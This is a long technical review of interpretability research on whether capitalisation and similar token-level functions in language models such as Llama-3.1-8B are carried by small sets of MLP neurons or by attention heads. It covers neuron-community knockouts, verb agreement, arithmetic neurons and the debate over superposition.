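One way to handle capital letters is to average over the surrounding text. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studied heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that spread their attention widely and whose weights depend little on content. Their combined output is close to a linear summary of the surrounding text, which Gibson used to find hundreds of first-layer neurons that respond to context. The abstract does not mention letter case, but the mechanism would suit it. For example, a head might give equal weight to the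 last 20 tokens and receive +1 from each token with an initial capital and −1 from every other token. The average would be +1.0 for text in capitals, −0.8 for ordinary prose with two capitals, and −1.0 for text without capitals. A neuron could easily use this average to distinguish capitals from ordinary prose. Distinguishing ordinary prose from the all-lower-case style of many chat messages would be harder, because their averages differ by only 0.2 and one extra capital moves the average by 0.1.

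In lower-case chat, a model would do better to check how earlier sentences began. *Induction heads* do something of this kind. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a text contains A followed by B and then A again, an induction head at the second A attends to B and predicts that B will come next. The match on A can be loose. If A is a full stop, a head at the current full stop could attend to the opening word of the previous sentence and pass on its case, even if not the word itself. This usually takes two heads in different layers, because an earlier head first has to record at B's position that a full stop came before it.

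At the start of a sentence, a neuron active at the full stop can begin the choice of a capital, but attention heads become necessary when the full stop might belong to an abbreviation. Names are different because the capital comes with the word. Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token *John* both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*). Because the token already starts with a capital, the model may not need a separate step to capitalise the name. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If capitals in names come from recalling the name, they may depend on just as many neurons, even if capitals at sentence starts depend on few.

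These jobs can also conflict. After a full stop in a lower-case chat, the rule for sentence starts favours *We*, but the style so far favours *we*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that neurons at the full stop always add 3 to the margin of *We* over *we*, and that heads reading earlier sentence openings add 1 in ordinary prose and subtract 5 in lower-case chat. In ordinary prose the margin is 4, and knocking out the heads lowers it only to 3. In the chat the margin is −2, and knocking out the same heads raises it to 3. A team that tested only ordinary prose would conclude that neurons capitalise sentences, while a team that tested only chats would attribute the choice mostly to heads, and each would be right about its own prompts.

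### No direct test of the division

Searches of research papers, news and posts on the forum LessWrong up to early December 2026 found no experiment that switches off and restores both neurons and attention heads while measuring a model's choice between capital and small letters. Shone and Dunlap switched off neurons in a November 2026 study, but they were investigating facts, not capitalization. The argument for a split between neurons and heads therefore rests on related functions that researchers have tested by intervention, such as the choice between *a* and *an*, verb agreement and the repair of typing errors. For capitals, the available evidence shows where a model carries information about case and how its attention and answers change when the case of the input changes.

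### Traces of case in embeddings, neurons and features

A real model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, has a direction like $u$ in the example above. An informal analysis found it by taking the average embedding of all tokens that begin with a capital and subtracting the average of all the others. After measuring how far each token lies along this direction, the analysis concluded that the model definitely represents upper case. The direction exists before the first layer runs, so neither heads nor neurons create it, and any component can read it.

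The method exaggerates the separation somewhat, because each token is measured against an average that includes it. If a random quarter of 32,000 random vectors of 4,096 numbers (the dimensions of Mistral's embedding table) were labeled "capital", the two groups would still lie about 0.8 standard deviations apart along the resulting direction. A stricter check would define the direction on half of the vocabulary and test it on the other half.

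The analysis was a reply to a report that language models do badly on multiple-choice questions about surface properties of text. Both findings can be true, because a model may encode the case of every token and still not use it to answer a question about case. The direction comes from the table of input embeddings. Mistral-7B scores possible next tokens with a separate matrix, so the result is evidence about how the model represents capitals in its input, and much weaker evidence about how it predicts them.

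Gurnee and colleagues looked for properties such as capitalisation in the neurons themselves. They studied seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using *sparse probes*: simple classifiers that try to detect a property of the text from only $k$ neurons in one layer. The properties numbered more than 100 and fell into ten groups. One group was the plain-text properties of a token, with whitespace and capitalisation as examples. To choose neurons, the researchers could compare each neuron's average activation on tokens with and without the property and keep those with the largest difference. They then fitted a classifier to the chosen neurons and scored it on new text by

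$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$, the precision, is the share of flagged tokens that really have the property, and $R$, the recall, is the share of tokens with the property that the classifier flags.

A neuron can score fairly well as a detector of one feature when it responds to something narrower. Suppose a neuron is active on every capitalised name and on nothing else, and names make up 60 of the 100 capitalised tokens in a sample. Its precision for "starts with a capital" is 1.0, its recall is 0.6, and its $F_1$ is 0.75, although it is never active on words capitalised only because they start a sentence.

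Gurnee and colleagues found that early layers often represent the properties they studied with small combinations of neurons, each of which also responds to unrelated things. Middle layers appeared to have dedicated neurons for broader contexts, such as whether the text is Python code. Neither pattern shows how many neurons a model uses to represent capitals. Finding a neuron that detects capitals would also be a modest result, because each token's case is fixed and already contained in its embedding. The neuron might have no effect on what the model writes, and only knocking it out could show whether it does.

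Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of the internal features of language models, lists a feature in layer 1 of Pythia-70M described as "the presence of capital letters or specific characters". Another language model, gpt-4o-mini, wrote the description, and the words "or specific characters" suggest that the feature is not purely about case. The feature comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions. It is a direction in the residual stream, to which the embeddings, heads and neurons all contribute, so its existence also does not favour neurons over heads.

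### What happens when the input is in capitals

Dillitzer and colleagues changed the case of the input and recorded attention and task scores in 13 models. Nine of the models handle only text, and the other four also take images. Of the nine text-only models, seven answer directly and two, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and gpt-oss-20B, write out their reasoning first. The text experiments used two multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, as well as SQuADv2, in which the model answers questions about a passage. In each prompt, the researchers changed the case of the correct answer separately from that of the surrounding text.

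They compared fifteen casing schemes. Three put the whole prompt in upper case, in lower case or with a capital on every word. The other twelve put the answer in upper case, title case, alternating case (*tArGeT*) or lower case and vary the casing of the surrounding text. The table shows MMLU-Pro accuracy in per cent for the seven models that answer directly.

| Model | Natural case | Whole prompt in capitals | Only the answer in capitals, rest lower case | Answer in alternating case, rest lower case |
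|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.5 | 21.7 | 29.5 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.6 | 28.1 | 44.4 | 21.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 14.5 | 13.3 | 17.0 | 17.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.9 | 23.9 | 32.2 | 19.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.8 | 29.7 | 45.1 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.1 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.7 | 51.7 | 61.8 | 52.9 |

Putting the whole prompt in capitals did not help. Accuracy fell slightly in five models and rose slightly in two, and no change exceeded 1.5 points. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-3-1B lost 6 points, or seven answers. Those scores move in steps of 0.85 points, which implies a test of about 117 questions.

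These small changes are good evidence that models recognise words regardless of case. Capitals increased the number of tokens in Qwen2.5-7B's prompts by 7.7%, so many words must have reached the model in unfamiliar pieces, yet it answered as well as before. Alternating case was more disruptive. When the correct option was in alternating case and the rest were in small letters, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 72.7% to 41.9%. The model may have failed to put the pieces together, or it may have understood the option and rejected it because it looked like an error; the scores do not show which. On MMLU-Pro, however, alternating case left Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy level and raised Gemma-3-1B's by almost 3 points.

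Capitalising the answer alone produced large gains, but the capitals were always on the correct answer. A model that favoured whichever option looked different would gain just as much, without understanding the question any better. The gains therefore don't establish Dillitzer and colleagues' interpretation that models have learned to treat upper case as a mark of importance. Capitalising one wrong option would test whether the model moves toward it, but none of the fifteen schemes does this. On SQuADv2, where the model composes an answer instead of picking an option, the benefit mostly disappeared. The share of exactly correct answers stayed the same in both Llama models, fell by 1.7 points in Mistral-7B and rose slightly in three other models.

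A separate experiment gives better evidence that a model registers contrasts in case. Dillitzer and colleagues used GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to generate 500 neutral sentences, chose one word in each, and asked Qwen2.5-7B which single word had received its "primary focus". With natural casing, Qwen named the chosen word in 12.6% of sentences. It did so in 93.0% when only that word was in capitals and the rest were in lowercase, and in 10.8% when the whole sentence was in capitals. Whether or not the model can report on its own attention, its answer depended on the contrast between a word and its neighbours, and a transformer needs attention heads to make that comparison. The experiment doesn't identify which heads are involved, or how much neurons contribute to the rest of the computation.

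### Why attention mass does not show that heads do the work

Dillitzer and colleagues measured *attention mass*, the share of attention that falls on the answer's tokens. They describe it as an average over all layers and heads in the main text, but over only the final layer's heads in the appendix. In Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over the three benchmarks, it rose by 2.1 percentage points when the answer was in capitals, by 2.8 points when the answer was in alternating case, and by 1.2 points when the whole prompt was in capitals. Putting the answer in capitals and the rest of the prompt in lowercase raised the answer's attention mass in all seven models that answer directly.

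Part of this increase may come from the tokeniser. According to the appendix, attention mass is summed over the answer's tokens, so splitting the answer into more tokens can raise the total. Qwen2.5-7B's prompts averaged 202 tokens. Putting only the answer in alternating case lengthened them by 4.4%, or about nine tokens, all of which must be in the answer. If each extra token received an average share of attention, nine tokens would add about 4 points, more than the measured increase. The same calculation for an answer in capitals gives 2.7 extra tokens and about 1.3 points, well over half of the measured increase.

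Dillitzer and colleagues reject this explanation because attention to the answer rose by similar amounts under two schemes, even though one lengthened prompts much more. Both schemes put the answer in alternating case, but prompts grew by 10.8% when the surrounding text was in capitals and by 4.4% when it was in lower case. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the capitals around the answer account for the difference in length. A prompt with a lower-case answer and capitals everywhere else already grows by 6.4%, which leaves 4.4% for the alternating case in the answer. The answer therefore gained about the same number of tokens under both schemes, so an explanation based on token counts also predicts similar rises.

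Their better argument comes from a subset of the 500 sentences in which, they write, changing the case altered neither the length nor the token IDs. They must mean only the length, since identical tokens would give the model identical input and its attention could not change. In this subset, attention to the chosen word still rose by 2.35 points with alternating case and by 0.54 points with capitals. Letter case therefore does seem to shift attention even without extra tokens, but the shift is small for plain capitals.

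A head's output depends on its value vectors as well as its attention weights, so even a large shift in the weights would not show that heads perform the function. A weight of 0.10 on a value vector of length 1 contributes 0.10, while a weight of 0.05 on one of length 6 contributes 0.30. Changing the case changes the tokens, which alters both the value vectors and the weights.

Neurons could be responsible for the shift in attention. A neuron in an early layer might be active on capitals and write a marker into the stream at that position. The keys of later heads, which are computed from the same stream, could then match their queries more strongly, which would increase attention to the word. In that case, knocking out the neuron would remove the shift, even though the measurement involves only heads. The experiment by Dillitzer and colleagues establishes that the case of the input causes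 attention to change, because nothing else about the wording differs, but not that the change in attention causes the change in the answers.

Several of the paper's own results suggest that attention and accuracy are only loosely linked. Alternating case drew the most attention and usually lowered accuracy. Prompts entirely in capitals raised attention to the answer but left accuracy about the same. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, Qwen2.5-7B solved 11.9% of problems with natural casing and 17.0% with the target words in capitals, which raised attention to those words by 0.26 points. It also solved 17.0% with the whole prompt in lowercase, which raised attention by only 0.004 points.

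The two reasoning models seemed to be exceptions, since neither their attention nor their accuracy changed much. Dillitzer and colleagues suggest that written-out reasoning makes models less sensitive to how the text looks. But on MMLU-Pro with natural casing, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 3.7% and gpt-oss-20B 0.3%, while random guessing would give about 10%. Most of their answers were probably not in a form the scorer could use, and scores that low have little room to fall. Reasoning cannot explain the attention results either, because the researchers recorded attention before the model generated its first token. Qwen3-4B-Thinking also paid very little attention to the answer even with natural casing. On ARC-Challenge, alternating case raised that attention from 0.006 to 0.010, or by roughly two-thirds. In Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 0.061 to 0.104, or by 70%. The two Qwen models may respond to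 case in much the same way, despite the large difference in percentage points.

Head 13 in layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B is the most useful lead for a future experiment. The shift in attention peaked in that layer, where the head gave the answer 18.9 points more attention when the answer was in alternating case. Dillitzer and colleagues did not knock out any heads, and they leave causal analysis to future work. One test would hold this head's attention weights at their natural-case values while the rest of the model processes the altered prompt. If accuracy recovered, the head's attention would be part of the reason for the errors; otherwise, the damage would lie in the altered tokens themselves or in other components. Even a positive result would not show that the head specialises in capitals. Luger and colleagues, who examined heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, warn that a head's behaviour on varied text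 "rarely matches what a narrow task suggests".

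## Which functions can a few neurons carry?

Choosing a word after *an* resembles choosing a capital after a full stop because, in both cases, the current token triggers a rule that narrows the choice of the next token without settling it. The *an* rule, which Shilov and colleagues tested in Llama-3.1-8B, is one of the clearest examples of a function that depends on a few neurons. They first searched for groups of neurons that matter together and then examined what each group does, so they did not set out to study articles.

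### Finding groups before naming their functions

Shilov and colleagues started with ten million passages, half from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical text. They added about half a million prompts from code, quizzes, foreign-language text and other sources. At the last token of each prompt, they computed an attribution score for every neuron and kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They left out the last two layers, where even a single prediction seemed to depend on many neurons.

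They then built a graph that links neurons appearing in the top five on the same prompts. Two neurons that are often in the top five will share many prompts by chance, so each link has a z-score, which measures how far the number of shared prompts exceeds what chance would produce. If one neuron is in the top five on 1% of ten million prompts and an unrelated neuron is there on 0.1%, they would share about 100 prompts, give or take 10. A count of 180 would give a z-score of about 8, the minimum for a link.

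An algorithm called Leiden divides the graph into groups, or "communities". It searches for the division that maximises

$$\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same community}} (z_{ij} - \gamma)$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the z-score of a pair (zero if there is no link) and $\gamma$ sets how demanding the grouping is. At $\gamma = 32$, the two neurons in the example would need to coincide on about 420 prompts before grouping them paid off; at $\gamma = 256$ they would need about 2,660. Low values give large, loose communities and high values give small, tight ones. No single value suits every function, so Shilov and colleagues pooled the results from six. They discarded communities of more than 128 neurons and set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which had reached the top five on more than 20% of prompts.

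Finally, Shilov and colleagues tested the communities on another ten million prompts. A community passes on a prompt if it meets the thresholds given earlier for necessity, sufficiency and layer necessity. They tried every run of consecutive entries in a community's list of layers, so a community can pass using only some of its layers. It also has many chances to pass, because a community spread over 12 layers has 78 such runs.

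### Six neurons after *an*

The community that contains the six *an* neurons is highly specific, since 99.7% of the 20,339 prompts it passed on ended in the article *an*. To find out how many *an* prompts depend on the community, Shilov and colleagues sampled 8,000 prompts ending in *an*, whether or not the community had passed on them, and intervened in the six layers that hold the neurons.

| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Mean change in the probability of the original top word |
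|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove all neurons except the four always-on ones | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six and the four always-on ones | 0.053 | 0.08 |

A KL divergence of 4.99 means the words the intact model predicted became about 147 times less probable, on a weighted geometric average ($e^{4.99} \approx 147$). With a divergence of 0.053, they became only about 5% less probable. The original top word had an average probability of 0.57, so a change of 0.42 removes most of it.

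Removing the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly everything in their layers. One possible explanation is that the roughly 86,000 other neurons raise the probability of words that fit the topic but not the article, such as *crucial* after *an*. When only the six are missing, nothing in those layers counteracts this.

Knocking out the six neurons had little effect on some prompts. After *to give you an*, the model still predicted *example*, presumably because other components recognise the whole phrase. The article rule and a memorised phrase can thus lead to the same word, and the six neurons are necessary only when the phrase doesn't already determine that word. Capitalisation after a full stop might show the same pattern when the next word is a name that the model would capitalise anyway.

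### Why no single neuron looks necessary

Shilov and colleagues tested all $2^6 = 64$ subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts on which the community had passed. They kept the other neurons in the six layers off, except for the four always-on ones. Below, a label such as L14 means the community's neuron in layer 14.

| Neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
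| L5 and L14 | 0.07 |
| L5 and L12 | about 0.2 |
| L2, L8, L12 and L13 | 0.65 |
| L14 alone | 0.68 |
| L2, L8 and L13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 recovers most of the effect by itself, yet removing it from the full set changes almost nothing. Someone who knocked out the six neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", in which the neurons contribute unequally to the same outcome and several different combinations are enough to produce it. The neurons don't form a chain in which each needs the one before it, since the layer 14 neuron works without the others.

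Other communities are more fragile. In the group of seven neurons that copies a file name such as *Delta.exe* from earlier in the prompt, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A small set can therefore consist of neurons that can nearly replace one another, or it can depend on a single neuron. A team studying capitals would need to test subsets to know which kind it had found.

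### The range of functions, and how much text they cover

The search produced thousands of communities. The examples below, all from Shilov and colleagues, give the model's top prediction and its probability before and after the knockout.

| Function | Neurons (layers) | End of the prompt | Intact | Knocked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose *is* or *are* after *there* | 9 (9) | *five envelopes so that there* | *are* (1.00) | *is* (0.65) |
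| Detect a plural *-s* | 9 (7) | *some NGOs* | *are* (0.13) | *leaders* (0.53) |
| Choose *st*, *nd*, *rd* or *th* | 21 (9) | *Last updated date: 22* | *nd* (1.00) | *th* (0.99) |
| Complete *each other* | 6 (5) | *come together to help* | *each* (0.81) | *their* (0.67) |
| Hold back the word *fraction* | 2 (1) | *we could conceivably give* | *fractions* (0.21) | *fractions* (0.74) |
| Close a bracket | 32 (8) | *class Solution(object* | *):* (0.96) | *:* (0.92) |
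| Multiply and divide | 42 (4) | *799 = 17 x* | *47* (1.00) | *43* (0.51) |

Shilov and colleagues used a language model, gpt-5.6-terra, to sort 5,281 communities by function. Of these, 42% handled common phrases and 20% suppressed a particular word. Grammar accounted for 3% of the communities but 15% of the prompts that the classified communities explained, since a rule about articles or agreement applies far more often than any one phrase. One formatting label covers capitalisation together with brackets, commas and dashes, so the totals don't show how many communities affect capitals, and none of the worked examples involves capitalisation.

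At least one community of neurons passed on 10.3% of the held-out prompts. A pass means that a few neurons account for what one or more layers contribute, not for the whole prediction. The share fell to 8.7% when a single community had to account for at least four layers, and to 3.3% for twelve. Communities of at most 16 neurons still covered 6.7% of prompts.

With thousands of communities and many ranges of layers to try, some passes will happen by chance. To estimate how many, Shilov and colleagues randomly swapped neurons between communities, keeping each community's size and layers. In a smaller experiment with communities built from one million prompts, the shuffled groups covered 2.9% of prompts and the real ones 9.9%. The 2.9% may not be entirely due to chance, because a shuffled group may still contain one neuron that is strong enough alone. Still, most of the real coverage depends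 on which neurons are grouped together. It also depends on the attribution score, since ranking neurons only by how active they were, without considering how the prediction would respond, covered at most 2.7% of prompts, no better than shuffling.

The other 90% of prompts are not evidence that most functions need many neurons. The search misses a function if its prompts are rare in the data, if attribution fails to identify its neurons, or if the clustering splits those neurons up. It also assigns each neuron to one community at a time, although a neuron may serve several functions.

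### What the intact heads leave open

Shilov and colleagues knocked out neurons only at the last token and left the attention heads intact. A function could therefore pass all three tests with six neurons even if it also required twenty heads.

In some cases heads must take part. To predict *are* after *Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there*, the model needs plural information from earlier in the sentence. The nine neurons in the table act at *there*, so heads have to bring that information forward from *cards* or *envelopes*. The experiment shows that the neurons can turn it into *are* within their nine layers, but not how many heads are involved. The *an* rule could in principle run without heads because *an* is the current token, though heads may still help to select *essential* from the many words that begin with a vowel. Shilov and colleagues did not test whether the rule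 works without heads, which would require knocking out heads and measuring the margin between vowel and consonant words.

### Verb agreement: about 100 to 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues asked how few neurons can carry subject-verb agreement when nearly all the others, in every layer, lose their signal. For each of four sentence patterns they ranked neurons on 300 pairs of prompts, such as *The parents* (next word *are*) and *The parent* (*is*), and tested the top-ranked set on 40 new pairs. They replaced all other neurons with their average values and tracked the margin $m$ between the two verb forms:

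$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the margin in the intact model, $m(C)$ the margin with only the set $C$ active, and $m(\varnothing)$ the margin with every neuron at its average. If these are 4.0, 3.7 and 1.0, faithfulness is $(3.7 - 1.0)/(4.0 - 1.0) = 0.9$. Completeness applies the same formula to the model *without* the set and should be near zero. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 brought both measures close to their ideal values.

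The formula subtracts the margin that remains when the neurons carry no signal. In the example, the heads and embeddings alone supply a margin of 1.0. If that margin were 0 and the other two were also lower by 1.0, faithfulness would still be 0.9. The heads keep running here too, so 200 neurons are enough to replace the rest of the neurons, but not necessarily the heads.

That also explains part of the gap between 200 neurons for agreement and nine for *is* or *are* after *there*. Shilov and colleagues removed neurons from nine layers at one token, which left 23 layers intact to do the rest. Arora and colleagues left no intact layers to do this. The functions also differ, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the method. But a neuron count means little unless we know how much of the model was still working during the test.

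Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse because researchers often examined the 4,096 numbers that an MLP block adds to the residual stream. Each of those numbers mixes the contributions of all 14,336 neurons in the layer. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations before this mixing, and the sets shrank by a factor of about 100. A better attribution method closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoder features. In a related experiment with the chat version of the same model, they found small sets of neurons that carry an intermediate step, such as identifying a city's state before naming the state capital. Altering those neurons changed the model's answer.

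### Addition: 28 neurons in one layer

The most detailed account of how a small set of neurons works comes from Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as *what month is six months after August?* The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February, rather than counting around a circle of twelve months. When Feucht and colleagues moved the relevant activity from the August question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14, and sometimes 114. Across all the month questions, this transfer produced the expected number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never produced a month.

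In layer 18, 28 neurons, or 0.2% of the layer, have output vectors that point largely into the part of the residual stream that holds the sum. Zeroing them cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in the layer cut it to 86%. Most of that smaller loss came from sums of two large numbers, so a few neurons outside the 28 probably help with those sums. The 28 included all but one of the neurons that mattered for months, weekdays and hours.

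Each neuron represents the sum's remainder after division by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. If the sum is 14, the remainders for 2, 5 and 10 are 0, 4 and 4, and all the remainders together identify the number. Two of the neurons represent only whether the sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed just those two, probability shifted from the right answer to neighbouring numbers.

Gated neurons suit this job because they multiply two values computed from their input. In about 17 of the 28, for questions about dates and times, the gate vector responds to one of the two numbers being added and the second input vector responds to the other. For example, one neuron's gate is active when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its second factor is active when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. Both conditions hold for six hours after 15:00, so the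 product correctly signals that the answer, 21, also leaves a remainder of 1.

Attention heads must first move the two numbers to the same token. Feucht and colleagues found that the number of months or hours to add reaches the last token at around layer 15, three layers before the addition. A few dozen neurons then do the arithmetic, although the knockouts covered only these neurons and not the heads. Feucht and colleagues don't assume that other models add in the same way.

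### Do related tasks use the same neurons?

Several tasks can use the same function, such as addition, so their small sets of neurons can overlap. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the neurons that matter for 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physics and social understanding, across six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Tasks in the same domain shared 11.1% to 14.2% of their important neurons, depending on the model, compared with 2.3% to 3.5% for tasks in different domains.

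Knockouts showed the same division. Removing the top 0.1% of neurons for a task's own domain lowered accuracy by 18.2% to 26.4%, while removing a matched set from other domains lowered it by 2.1% to 3.8%. This suggests that the neurons are partly specialised by domain. Even among related tasks, more than 85% of each task's important neurons were unique to it. In Llama-3.1-8B, which is smaller than any of the six models, 0.1% would be about 459 neurons. Broad abilities therefore seem to need far more neurons than the six for *an*, and removing hundreds still left most of the accuracy intact.

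### Are neurons the right units?

For several years, most interpretability researchers would have thought it hopeless to look for functions in single neurons. The knockout results above hold whether or not that view is right, because a set of neurons can be sufficient for a function even if each neuron also does other things. But if neurons routinely combine unrelated functions, knocking out the neurons for capitals would damage other functions too, and no choice of neurons would separate the functions cleanly.

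The doubts began with the observation that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which is called *polysemanticity*. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 study of a one-layer model, Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of neurons out of 14, and the median neuron scored 0. The usual explanation for polysemanticity was *superposition*. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes superposition as the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles, and distinguishes it from polysemanticity, which is observed. Neurons could also respond to several things for other reasons, for instance if the features are exactly at right angles but don't line up with single neurons.

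Two neurons can represent three features through superposition if the features' directions are 120° apart. When one feature is present with strength 1, measuring along its own direction gives 1 and measuring along either of the others gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into 0. If two features occur together, each measures only 0.5, so the scheme works well only when features rarely coincide. Each neuron also responds to a mixture of features. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread introduced such toy models in 2022 as a setting in which one can fully understand how polysemanticity arises.

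If real models did this, researchers would need to recover the directions before they could study anything. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues took this approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and much of the field followed. However, the learned features only approximate the model. In 2024, Bushnaq estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model's residual stream made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq later joined Shilov and colleagues in their work on neurons.

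#### The case for neurons

In October 2026, the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its founding examples. One was a circuit that Cammarata had helped to find in the image model InceptionV1. The circuit seemed to spread a car detector over several dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it, but according to Cammarata, none do. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

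Cammarata's explanation for most of the remaining mixtures is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters *iy* came to detect *diy*, and then *do it yourself*, which doesn't contain *iy*. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B counted each sign of a neuron's activation as a separate "pole". About 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns against relying on the 90% figure, because it changes with the cut-off for weak activations and with what counts as one function. This flexibility also weakens the argument, since someone who sees only the finished neuron could find a story connecting almost any two patterns. The best evidence for recursive generalization therefore comes from watching neurons develop during training.

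Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, tried to make the claim measurable in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They generated a written description of each neuron and gave it to another language model, which could then tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description, they undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing it. The descriptions work best for strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range, where neurons also have most of their influence.

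Their sparsity test removed the weakest 92.2% of activations and raised the loss by 2.9%, but that percentage covers only the few MLPs, or "experts", chosen for each token. Every layer of this model also has a shared expert that is always on. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that the test kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, and left the shared expert alone. Counting the shared expert raises the share kept to about 18%. According to inneratom-ai, who also ran the test on 22 other models, ranking all the active neurons together would lower the share to 12% for the same loss.

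The other qualification concerns reasoning, which Tigges and colleagues restored with "double-negative" activations, where both factors of a gated neuron are negative. SiLU's output for a negative input never exceeds 0.28 in magnitude, so these activations tend to be small, and a rule that keeps the strongest activations will tend to discard them. If reasoning depends on them, average loss is a poor measure of what a sparse model has lost. A test of capitalisation that discarded weak neurons could go wrong in the same way.

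Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic fellows, answered three objections to neurons by examining what a neuron adds as well as what activates it. They read a neuron's output vector with the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) describe as a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers.

They disputed the objection that neurons mix concepts, finding that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron promotes the same token, *John*, for both a password cracker and a Gospel, so its output is consistent even though its triggers seem unrelated. They also disputed the objection that representations change from layer to layer. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They largely accepted the third objection,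 that facts are spread over many neurons, but found that the neurons involved in a fact generally represented something related to it.

The test behind the 1% figure checks only whether a neuron does two jobs at once, so a neuron that does unrelated jobs on different prompts would pass. Knocking out that neuron would still remove both functions. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers, and that they steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

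#### Where superposition may remain

Superposition could occur in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors (2026) takes this view in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, arguing that superposition everywhere would create too much noise and that the stream needs compression far more than the neurons do. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, 458,752 neurons write to a stream in which at most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to one another, so their output vectors must overlap even if the neurons themselves are free of superposition. A neuron that promotes capitals will therefore also have a slight effect along directions that other components use, and knocking out the neuron removes that effect too.

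Some evidence still suggests that neurons are not the best units for explaining a network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that explanations of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, were less complete and harder to understand when based on neurons than when based on principal components, the directions along which activity varies most. AlexNet is neither a language model nor a transformer, so this result is only weak evidence about Llama.

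Describing a neuron only by its output vector could also miss part of its function, because the vector's effect may depend on its strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths. A neuron also adds one fixed vector at varying strengths, so in principle it could have one effect when weakly active and another when strongly active.

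Most of the strongest evidence for small sets of neurons comes from Goodfire, whose researchers took part in the work of Shilov, Feucht, Tigges and their colleagues. Arora and colleagues and the Anthropic fellows reached compatible results elsewhere. The choice of text is also a concern. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that the field set out to explain what models do in unexpected situations, and neurons that look simple on ordinary text may not look simple there. For example, lower-case messages, in which a model has to leave out the capital, are common in everyday use, but a search through Wikipedia, mathematics and educational web pages will find very few of them among thousands of sentences that open with a capital.

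## What is lost when attention heads are knocked out, compared with neurons?

The experiments on small sets of neurons left the attention heads running, so they cannot show how many heads the same functions need. Other researchers have knocked out heads and left the neurons running, and a few have knocked out heads and neurons separately on the same task. None of them measured capitalisation, and the closest study is about misspelt words.

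### Five heads for mathematics, coding, swearing or rhyming

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for attention heads that particular abilities depend on, in three Llama and three Qwen2.5 models trained to follow instructions. They knocked out many heads at once and worked out afterwards which ones had caused the losses. Finding five heads in Llama-3.1-8B this way took only 100 or 200 evaluations of the model. The obvious search, which knocks out each head separately, keeps the most damaging one knocked out, and repeats with the rest, takes 5 × 1,024 = 5,120.

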